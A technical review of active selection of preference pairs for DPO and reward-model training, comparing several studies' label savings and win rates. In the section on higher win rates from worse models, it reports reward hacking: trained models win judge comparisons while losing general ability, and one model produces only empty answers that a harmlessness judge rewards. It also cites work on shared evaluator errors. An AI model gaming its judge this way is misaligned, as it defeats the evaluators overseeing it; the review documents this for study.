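One way to decide what to label is to show editors the pairs on which a reward model and a judge disagree. Most researchers working on active selection instead use the model being trained to score a large pool of unlabelled pairs. A fair comparison is with a random baseline, which uses the same training and the same number of labelled pairs, but draws the pairs at random.

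### The loop of Active Preference Learning

The most direct evidence below a thousand labels comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They repeat five steps:

1. Draw a few thousand prompts at random (4,000 for film reviews, 2,048 for summaries).
2. Have the latest model write two answers to each prompt.
3. Score every pair.
4. Send the 128 pairs with the highest scores to the annotator.
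5. Go back to the starting model, train it with DPO on all the labels collected so far, and return to step 1.

Restarting the training each round makes the comparison between selection rules cleaner, but it takes a lot of compute. Each restart takes 50 or 70 passes over the labelled pairs. For film reviews, the model also writes 8,000 answers to obtain 128 labels.

One of the two scores is answer entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about what to write. Muldrew and colleagues estimate it by sampling eight answers to a prompt and averaging their negative log-probabilities. They sum the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so prompts that lead to long answers tend to score higher. Answer entropy differs from the entropy sampling described under theory, which selects pairs whose two answers are predicted to be about equally likely to win.

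The other score is the size of the implicit reward gap, |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|. The rule picks pairs for which the model is most confident about the winner. This looks backwards, since a label that the model can already predict contains little information. The argument for it rests on how DPO learns. DPO multiplies each pair's update by

w = σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w))

where y_w is again the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. If the model gives the two answers equal rewards, w is 0.5. With a gap of 2, w is 0.88 if the model has ranked the pair wrongly and 0.12 if it has ranked it correctly. A confident mistake therefore changes the model much more than a near-tie does.

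But a confident correct ranking changes the model much less than a confident wrong one. On average, pairs with a gap of 2 get more weight than near-ties only if the model ranks more than half of those pairs wrongly. Large updates therefore don't fully explain any success of the rule. Answers with very different implicit rewards may also differ more in content, which would make the annotator's choice clearer and give the model more to learn from.

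### Results from 128 to 768 labels

Muldrew and colleagues used two language models with about 800 million parameters each, one to complete film reviews in a positive tone and the other to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and later judged the trained models on 1,024 test prompts. GPT-4 was fairly consistent. When asked twice about 50 pairs, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

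The table shows the share of comparisons won, averaged over nine random seeds. The comparisons were against the untrained model on film reviews and against a human-written summary on Reddit posts. The combined rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then picks the pairs with the largest reward gap.

| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
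| Film reviews, 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews, 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries, 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The rules perform equally well at 128 labels, as expected, because the latest model and the starting model are identical before any training. Every implicit reward is therefore zero, and the reward-gap rule cannot distinguish between pairs. The rule gives no benefit to anyone who can collect only a hundred or so labels.

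After that, choosing pairs by reward gap helps. On film reviews it scores 0.82 with 256 labels. Random choice would need roughly 440 labels to match that, or about 1.7 times as many, judging by its results at 256 and 512. At 512 labels the ratio falls to about 1.4. The combined rule saves slightly more there, since it scores higher with 512 labels than random choice does with 768. In each case the reward-gap rule saves fewer than 200 labels, which would cost less than $60 at the crowdworker price in AlpacaFarm. The saving matters more when specialists have to do the labelling.

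On summaries, the four-point lead at 512 labels is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. But random choice gained only one point between 256 and 512 labels, and when the curve is that flat, the ratio of labels saved means little. Choosing by entropy alone made almost no difference on film reviews and added a point or two on summaries.

Models trained on randomly chosen pairs also improved much faster here than in the experiments with Mistral 7B, where a thousand labels barely changed the score. The tasks here were narrower, and a positive tone is a simple preference to learn. The models also trained on their own answers and used each label dozens of times.

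These models were small even in 2024, and one is from the 2019 GPT-2 family. The results are good evidence that choosing pairs can help, but weak evidence of how much it would help a current model on a broad range of tasks. Later studies used larger models and changed the selection rule.

### Varied pairs for a reward model

Shen and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs with their Fisher-information rule produces a better reward model. The rule favours a varied set of pairs whose answers differ a lot but have no obvious winner. They compared it with random choice and with other rules, including ones that pick near-ties, pairs with the largest reward gaps, or the most varied pairs regardless of which answer is likely to win.

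The reward model was a small network that took its input from a fixed language model (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B). In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten stored answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. A large reward model labelled batches of 125 to 1,000 of these pairs. The researchers tested how well the small network ranked 500 new answers to a prompt and how good its top choice was.

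The Fisher-information rule and a version that also takes earlier labels into account did best on Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, and gave steadier results than the other rules over five random seeds. Smaller batches worked better, presumably because the rule could adapt more often. Frequent updates are practical because retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes minutes. With a full language model, each update would take far longer.

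Letting annotators compare answers to different prompts improved every selection rule, especially near-tie selection. For example, an annotator might have to judge whether a recipe answers its question better than a poem fulfils its request. Such comparisons give each rule far more pairs to choose from. A reward model that scores single answers can label them easily, but people may find them confusing, and experiments with a simulated annotator can't measure how much that would reduce accuracy.

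Shen and colleagues report their results as curves and don't calculate how many labels the rule saves. They also stop at picking the best of 500 answers, so the experiments don't show whether a language model trained with the better reward model would improve.

### Using the language model's own gradients

Because a language model's internal representations change as it trains, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use its gradients instead. The gradient of an answer's implicit reward is a list of how much that reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. If two answers have very different gradients, a label on the pair can move the model in a direction that matters. The score is

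√((g₁ − g₂)ᵀ V⁻¹ (g₁ − g₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients and V summarizes the pairs already chosen. Dividing by V lowers the score of pairs that resemble earlier ones. V is updated after every choice, including within a batch, which limits near-duplicates. The formula matches the remaining variance from the theory of D-optimal design, with gradients as the features. But it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so it gives near-ties no special preference.

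A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers.

The experiments tested the rule on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, using summarization and long-form question answering tasks. In each round, the rule selected 50 pairs to label from 3,000 candidates, built from 1,000 prompts with three answers each. A reward model trained on human comparisons both labeled the pairs and graded the results on 100 prompts, so the trained models may partly have learned its quirks.

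With the same number of labels, ActiveDPO generally earned higher rewards than random choice and two other selection rules. The advantage varied, and in one comparison all the methods finished at about the same level. Lin and colleagues suggest that the choice of pairs matters less for larger models. If so, these rules would be less useful for current systems. They do not report how many labels ActiveDPO saves.

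The study also independently tested the reward-gap rule. The rule did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama-2. The proposed explanation is that while the model's rankings are poor, the rule finds pairs that the model ranks wrongly and that are useful to label. Once the rankings improve, the model already ranks most pairs with a large gap correctly, so labeling them improves the model little. This fits how DPO weights pairs. It doesn't explain why the rule did well in the first round on Llama-2, when every reward gap was still zero. That result must be due to chance or some other detail of the method.

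Another experiment in *ActiveDPO* suggests that the best pairs to label may depend on the model. The researchers made two versions of Gemma-2B by fine-tuning it on different sets of demonstrations, then trained each version on each of three preference sets. One preference set gave the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A developer may therefore have to choose pairs again for each new model, and labels bought for an old model may be less useful for the new one.

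### Choosing between answers from 30 models

ActiveUltraFeedback works on a larger scale and takes its answers from other models. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, to answer prompts from UltraFeedback. Qwen 3 235B judged the answers.

The selection rules estimate the uncertainty in each answer's reward from how much several small reward models disagree. Suppose the plausible reward is 1 to 3 for answer A, −2 to 0 for answer B and −3 to 2 for answer C. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is A and C, because A's reward could be as high as 3 and C's as low as −3. The label then helps show whether C is bad. A related rule, DRTS, draws a random reward for each answer from its plausible range, then does so again, and pairs the highest answer from the first draw with the lowest from the second.

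The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B, an open model that had learned only from demonstrations, on each resulting dataset. The table shows gains over that starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four tests, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column shows a separately trained reward model's gain on RewardBench 2.

| How the two answers are chosen | Answers judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
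|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Least certain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that both look good (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Judged best against judged worst (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

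With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 random ones, a 6- to 12-fold saving. The reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection, only a 1.5-fold saving. Even 5,000 pairs is five times the thousand-label baseline, so the study provides little evidence about training with a few hundred labels.

DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, gave the best DPO score without using a judge. It assumes that the answer from the 32-billion-parameter model is better than the one from a much smaller model in the same family. This suggests that DPO benefited mostly from having a strong answer paired with a weak one, and that the labels added little. The large models in the pool wrote many of the good answers, so the 8-billion-parameter model was partly learning to imitate better models. A developer whose pairs all come from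 one model shouldn't expect a similar saving in labels.

AlpacaEval 2.0 accounts for much of the gain. Averaged over the other three tests, DRTS gained 8.3 points, DeltaQwen 7.7 and random choice 3.6. DeltaQwen did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related training methods, while DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top. Random choice also did well with IPO and SimPO, but only with a lot of data.

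The reward-model gains look less secure than the DPO gains. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2. Both are close to the 27.8 that random choice scored in the main comparison, though the settings may have differed. In the same repeats, DPO gains averaged 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still far above random choice.

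Variety can also matter when all the answers come from one model. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) samples up to 128 answers per prompt from Mistral 7B and selects two for labelling that differ from each other and are typical of the whole set. A reward model acts as the annotator. With a fixed number of labels, results kept improving as the number of sampled answers grew, while those of the rival method, West-of-N, got worse. West-of-N has every sampled answer ranked to find the best and worst, so with more answers per prompt the same budget covers fewer prompts.

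### The case for near-ties

The success of large gaps conflicts with the results of Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They used a Llama-3-8B model that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations and then trained with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs to write eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. They compared three ways of choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt: the smallest implicit reward gap, the largest gap, and random choice. In a separate test, they took one random pair per prompt and ranked the prompts by that pair's gap.

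Choosing near-ties gave the best results in both tests, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps did worse than choosing at random. In the second test, adding the remaining 5,000 pairs made models trained on the 15,000 smallest gaps worse, while adding the 5,000 near-ties improved models trained on the 15,000 largest gaps. Over three rounds with 5,000 labels each, the model trained on near-ties kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then got worse.

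The near-ties were harder for the model, which predicted the annotator's choice 54% to 55% of the time on them and 61% to 63% of the time on pairs with large gaps. But the annotator was PairRM, which isn't inconsistent on close calls the way people are. Yang and colleagues also treat every label as equally expensive, although close calls probably take people longer. The advantage of near-ties would therefore probably shrink with human annotators.

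Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier reward-gap results to different starting points. Muldrew and colleagues began with models that had no preference training and had only a few hundred labels, so many confident rankings were wrong. After 10,000 labels, most large gaps belong to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The reward-gap rule's results on Llama-2 fit this explanation, which suggests that a project could label pairs with large gaps first and near-ties later. Neither study tested such a switch or found how many labels should come before it.

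One experiment compared ways to divide a labeling budget across three rounds of near-tie selection. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 13.5% when the largest round came first, 13.1% when the rounds were equal, and 12.1% when the largest came last. The differences are small, but it makes sense that early labels help more, because they improve the model that writes the later answers.

### The case for dropping hard pairs

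Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs do more harm than good. They measure a pair's difficulty by the DPO loss of models trained on other parts of the same dataset. The loss is 0.13 if a model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 2, and 2.13 if it ranks the pair incorrectly with the same gap. The hardest pairs are therefore those the models confidently misrank, which are the pairs Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find.

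Difficulty was a stable property of the pairs. The order in which models learned to rank the answers in 300 test pairs was much the same across model families and training samples. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 15.1% to 27.1%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 18.2% to 24.9%. Answers also became longer, and the gains on MT-Bench were only 0.1 and 0.3 points out of ten.

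Wrong labels probably aren't the main cause of the harm. The researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, but this didn't prevent the harm. They conclude that most hard pairs are beyond the model's ability rather than mislabelled. This test is limited, because if half the labels in that group were wrong, reversing all of them would correct one half and make the other half wrong. A more careful correction, which reversed only labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's rankings, raised the Mistral score by just 0.3 points.

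Experiments with models of different sizes support the explanation based on ability. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, training current large models would require discarding little data.

This method saves no labels, because measuring a pair's difficulty requires its label. It would also be hard to use on a small seed set. With 500 labels, each model used to measure difficulty would be trained on only 250, and developers would then discard labels they had already paid for. A smaller model's difficulty ranking did help a larger model, though less than the larger model's own ranking. Developers may therefore be able to learn from an existing dataset which kinds of pair to avoid, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

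This finding is compatible with the success of the reward-gap rule at a few hundred labels. A confident mistake after 250 labels may result from the small sample, and correcting it helps. A mistake that remains after training on 30,000 pairs is more likely to involve an odd label, a fine distinction or a fact the model hasn't learned. The same measure of surprise can therefore select useful pairs early in training and harmful ones later.

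### A better reward model or a better language model

The studies differ in so many ways that their preferred rules can't be ranked against one another:

| Study | What worked best | What the researchers trained | Labels | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Large gaps | Models under 1 billion parameters, with no preference training | 128 to 768 | The model in training |
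| Shen and colleagues | Moderate gaps and varied pairs | A small reward model | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | Ten stored answers per prompt |
| Lin and colleagues | Varied gradients | Models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with no preference training | Batches of 50 | The model in training |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large gaps | An 8-billion-parameter model, with no preference training | 5,000 to 60,000 | 30 other models |
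| Yang and colleagues | Near-ties | An 8-billion-parameter model, after DPO on 10,000 pairs | Up to 20,000 | The model in training |
| Gao and colleagues | Easy pairs | Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with no preference training | About 7,000 or 60,000, all labelled beforehand | Existing datasets |

Part of the dispute comes from different goals. A reward model has to rank answers correctly, including close ones, so it benefits from labels on pairs whose winner is in doubt. Zhao and Jun prove their results for this goal. DPO also uses each pair to make the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, so a pair with an excellent answer and a terrible one is useful for training even if everyone could have guessed the label.

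ActiveUltraFeedback provides the best evidence that the best pairs for training a reward model differ from the best pairs for DPO, because it kept the prompts, judge and starting model the same. Choosing the least certain comparison gave a reward model about two points better than random choice did, but a DPO model three points worse. DeltaQwen's pairs, which had an obvious winner, gave the best DPO model and by far the worst reward model. Yang and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, since near-ties gave them a better DPO model. The most likely reason is that all their answers came from the model being trained. Even a large gap between two of its own answers doesn't give the model a much better answer to learn from, whereas a far larger model can supply one.

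If this account is right, it may be worth combining active selection with a method like CW-PO, so that people label the doubtful pairs and DPO trains mostly on the obvious ones. The experiments here use the same pairs for labeling and training, so they can't show whether using different pairs for each would save more labels.

To settle the dispute, an experiment would need to start from a current model, test each selection rule with both sources of answers, and collect a few hundred human labels for each combination. Human labels matter because all the active-selection experiments above used simulated annotators, which probably overstate the benefit of choosing near-ties more than that of other selection rules. The experiment would also need many repeated runs, because the gains below a thousand labels are small and a 2026 test found no advantage for the reward-gap rule over random choice.

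## Online exploration with 200,000 labels, and a test in which random choice did as well

Two studies from spring 2026 reached opposite conclusions about active selection. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a well-known selection rule had no consistent advantage over random choice. In both studies the model kept writing new answers as it learned, but the studies had different baselines and used each label differently.

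### Four ways of using the same labels

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter model in Google's open Gemma family that had been trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It calculated each answer's chance of winning and picked the winner at random according to those chances, which made the labels inconsistent, as human labels are. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of winning lost three times in ten.

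They compared four algorithms:

- **Offline:** The starting model writes all the answers. A reward model learns from the labels, and the language model then trains against that reward model.
- **Periodic:** After every 25,600 labels, the latest language model takes over writing the answers. The researchers then retrain both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- **Online:** Labels arrive in batches of 64, and both models change a little after each batch. The language model writes 16 answers to every prompt, and the annotator compares two of them drawn at random.
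- **Information-directed exploration:** This works like the online algorithm, but the annotator compares the two answers whose ranking is most uncertain.

In the online algorithm, a label affects the language model only through the reward model. For each batch of 64 labels, the language model trains on 256 pairs, of which the annotator saw only 64. Each of the other 192 pairs an answer that the reward model scores highly with one that it scores poorly. Half of the 256 come from prompts outside the labelled batch. The language model therefore learns mostly from synthetic preferences, produced by a reward model that improves with every batch.

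Information-directed exploration trains in a similar way, so it can send the annotator pairs where the better response is uncertain and still train the language model mostly on pairs where one response is clearly better.

### A nudge that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods often improve for a while and then get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with a small change to the language model's update. When the model compares an answer y with another answer to prompt x, it changes the probability of y in proportion to

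(p − ½ + ε) × gradient of log π(y|x)

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that y wins, and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

Each pair enters the update in both orders. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the update pushes the better answer up and the worse one down, each with a strength of 0.2. With a nudge ε of 0.05, a value made up for illustration, the strengths become 0.25 up and 0.15 down.

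A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, and returning to a version saved before the collapse gave a lower win rate than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. One likely reason is that making an answer less likely frees probability that can go to any other text, including text that nobody has sampled or scored. With the nudge, each pair gives a net push towards answers the model writes.

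### Labelling the pair that divides the ensemble

To estimate uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues add an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each member combines a fixed random network with one that learns from the labels. On answers like those already labelled, the learning network can correct for the random one. On unfamiliar answers, the effects of the random networks remain, so the members' outputs differ. This adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

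Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member gives a probability that the first answer wins, and the rule selects the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance. Here is an invented example with four members:

| Pair | The members' probabilities | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
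| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.00125 |

For pair B, the squared distances from the average are 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.125. The rule picks B because B has the largest variance, which is the reducible part of the uncertainty. A rule based on large reward gaps would pick C.

Differences in the predicted reward gap matter little if the members predict the same winner. Two members that predict gaps of −1 and 1 produce a variance of 0.053, while two that predict gaps of 3 and 5, which are just as far apart, produce a variance of only 0.0004.

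The rule can avoid pairs of near-duplicate answers from the first batch, before there are any labels, because the untrained networks tend to disagree more about answers that differ in content. The reward-gap rule can't yet distinguish between pairs at that stage. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

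Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the same idea earlier in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, training reward models on 4,096 human comparisons of summaries drawn from a stored collection. Choosing comparisons by ensemble variance did not significantly improve accuracy over random choice. In a separate test, the ensemble's disagreement was weakly related to its errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

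The fixed random networks in the DeepMind ensemble should keep its members more varied. Choosing among newly written answers may also help, since a stored collection may contain few informative pairs. But the 2022 study had a budget of only a few thousand human labels, so it is the more relevant test for a small project.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores from an ensemble, even a varied one, are not enough on their own to identify an error that all its members share. If every member adds the same undeserved bonus to long answers, the bonus doesn't change how much they disagree, so a rule based on disagreement won't favor the labels that would correct it. They also ran a small DPO experiment that chose prompts by disagreement between judges. Its three runs beat random choice by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 on another judge's score, which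 is too little evidence to rule out chance.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. The win rate was the average chance of beating the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The same simulator supplied the training labels and calculated these chances, so the win rates may partly reflect quirks of the simulator that the models learned.

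Online updating and choosing which pairs to label both helped. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter issue that reviews the study, reports that online updating with random pairs beat offline training but did worse than information-directed exploration. Asghari and colleagues show the separate contributions only as curves and do not say how many labels each one saved.

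The online algorithm's lead over the offline one also has several possible causes. The online algorithm uses fresh answers and the nudge, and it trains the language model on pairs with high and low reward scores, while the offline algorithm trains it on random pairs. A developer with a fixed set of labels might get some of the same benefit by using the reward model to choose training pairs.

The periodic algorithm could not help at 20,000 labels because it first changes its model after 25,600. Until then, it is the same as the offline algorithm.

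Asghari and colleagues do not give win rates for the first few thousand labels. A thousand labels would fill only 16 batches, giving the reward model about 16 updates. Their curves plot the number of labels on a logarithmic scale, which makes trends over large ranges easier to see but doesn't establish a saving in labels at the start.

An earlier DeepMind study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), is more informative about this range. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues trained only a small reward network and left the language model unchanged. They measured progress by having the reward network pick the best of 100 answers. Choosing pairs by ensemble variance worked very well in the early batches but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which looks for two answers that each have some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000 labels to match the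 performance reached with 30,000 labels on ordinary pairs.

That is encouraging for projects with a few thousand labels, although picking the best of 100 answers is easier than training a model to write a good one. The saving did not depend on consistent labels, since the simulated annotator gave the same verdict on a repeated comparison only 62% of the time on average. The saving appeared to grow as labels accumulated, which suggests it is smaller at the start.

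Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule fell behind because it kept selecting answers for labeling that were already known to be poor. This is probably less of a problem when the language model learns too, since it gradually stops writing those answers. That may be why the rule worked well in the 2026 study.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match a billion offline labels with a million of its own. To get this figure, they fit the win rate of each algorithm with a curve of the form

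w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. They then extend both curves and compare the numbers of labels at which they reach the same win rate.

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts. A million labels is five times that number, and a billion is 5,000 times. No run tested whether either curve holds at those sizes. Small errors in b have a large effect over that range, and the slow growth of the offline curve inflates the saving further. The Weekly Salt also treats the tenfold result as solid within the simulator and the thousandfold figure as a projection.

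The curve is also a poor guide to small budgets. When n equals a, it gives a win rate of 50%, which means no improvement over the starting model. For any smaller n, it gives less than 50%, which would mean that the first labels always make the model worse.

With two curves of this form, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. If it is tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, the same power law gives about twofold at 5,000 and no saving at about 3,000. Below that, the method would do worse than offline training. A thousandfold projection at a million labels is therefore compatible with no benefit at a thousand, though these numbers are not a sound basis for planning a small project.

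Asghari and colleagues say they do not give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The further work they propose includes choosing prompts as well as answers, representing uncertainty in the language model itself, and extending the method to longer conversations. They chose an annotator much larger than Gemma to make the results more likely to carry over to people, but did not test the method with people. They also report no separate measure of the trained models' general abilities.

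### When random choice did as well

Oh and colleagues did measure general abilities. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO, in which each model keeps writing new answers and learning from labels on them. Each setting used 10,000 examples on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. The labels came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family or from three reward models: DeBERTa (the weak one), Skywork, and Beaver (which specialized in safety).

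The selection rule was the combined one from Active Preference Learning, which selects first for high answer entropy and then for large reward gaps. It had beaten random choice with a few hundred labels. The random baseline drew pairs from the same kind of fresh answers.

The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs. Win rates are against the starting model, and accuracy changes are in percentage points across seven standard benchmarks.

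| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
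| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Across all tests, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. It won all six that used a GPT-5-family judge, some by a clear margin. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on selected pairs did no better than the starting model, while the model trained on randomly chosen pairs reached a win rate of 54.7%. Repeated runs varied by less than a percentage point.

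Oh and colleagues attribute random choice's good results to pretraining and to the fresh answers, which are already varied and relevant. The selection rule is another likely cause, since it picks pairs with large gaps, and a model probably learns little from those after thousands of labels. The reported results are for the end of training, so the rule may still have helped during the first few hundred labels.

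With selection, a cycle of choosing pairs, getting labels and updating the model also took about 20 times as long as with random choice (181 seconds compared with 9). For a project with human annotators, this extra time is a weaker argument against the rule than the lack of a reliable gain. At an assumed $3 an hour for the processor, it costs about 14 cents per cycle, which is less than one crowdworker comparison at AlpacaFarm's price.

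### Higher win rates from worse models

Some models learned to score well with the judge while losing general ability. When the weak DeBERTa model judged harmlessness, models could win more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over ten points. When asked what naphthalene does, one such Llama model replied that an election had not been rigged.

A few collapsed runs can dominate the averages. For Llama with random choice, the win rate averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, so at least one of the three runs must have ended below 30%. The run that lost the most ability may not have been among those with the highest win rates. Qwen3-1.7B gives clearer evidence of a mismatch between win rate and accuracy. With random choice, its win rate was consistently close to 98%, but its accuracy fell by about five points, with little variation between runs.

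The most extreme example is Gemma-2B, trained on harmlessness with Beaver as the judge. Its answers averaged 206 characters at the start. After 200 training steps, 10 of 16 sampled answers were empty, and after 500 steps all of them were, with a win rate above 70%. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, and the judge apparently gave more weight to that than to any content.

This failure is harder to detect than the collapse that the affirmative nudge prevents. In the DeepMind experiments, collapse lowered the win rate, so researchers could see it and respond. When a judge rewards empty answers, researchers would find the problem only by running a separate test or reading the answers.

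Selection did seem to protect Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Its accuracy hardly changed with selection, but with random choice it fell by an average of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa because some runs collapsed. Pairs with large reward gaps may have been safer to train on because DPO makes smaller updates when the model already ranks a pair correctly.

That protection did not extend to general instructions. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with DeBERTa's labels, lost 9.4 points with selection and gained 1.1 with random choice. Three runs are too few to measure how often such collapses happen, so the harmlessness results are a weak reason to adopt the rule. A more direct safeguard would be to check benchmark accuracy during training and stop when it falls.

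Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They also note that their two data sources leave out areas such as coding and long reasoning, and that the relationship between judges and selection rules needs more study.

### Why the two results differ

Different baselines explain part of the conflict. The tenfold saving is for information-directed exploration over offline training, while Oh and colleagues compare selection with random choice when both are online. The matching comparison in the DeepMind study is between its two online algorithms. Selection still helped there, but Asghari and colleagues do not quantify the gain.

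The two selection rules also favor nearly opposite kinds of pairs. Ensemble variance favors pairs whose winner is uncertain because the reward model lacks information. The reward-gap rule favors pairs on which the model is already confident, so we can infer little about ensemble variance from that rule's failure after thousands of labels.

Labelling pairs whose winner is uncertain is more useful when there is a separate reward model. Suppose two answers are equally clear but one is more accurate, and the ensemble can't confidently predict which will win. The label can teach the reward model how much accuracy matters, and the language model can then learn from other pairs that differ more in accuracy. Ordinary DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pair, which may contain no especially good answer to imitate.

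ActiveUltraFeedback fits this explanation, since choosing the least certain comparison hurt DPO but raised a reward model's score by just under two points. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below two points on the reward-model test as too small to be significant, so the evidence that this method hurts DPO is stronger than the evidence that it helps a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, which did better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm.

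The choice of judge could explain some of the remaining difference. Asghari and colleagues used one simulator for both labels and grading. Oh and colleagues found that selection did better when Beaver was the judge, while random choice did better under the GPT-5 family. A result from one simulator may therefore depend on that simulator, especially when it also does the grading.

The most plausible explanation is that selecting pairs by ensemble variance works because a reward model can apply what it learns from each label to many other pairs, whereas the reward-gap rule with DPO wastes labels once the model has learned the basics. The two studies differ in both selection rule and training method, so neither tests this directly.

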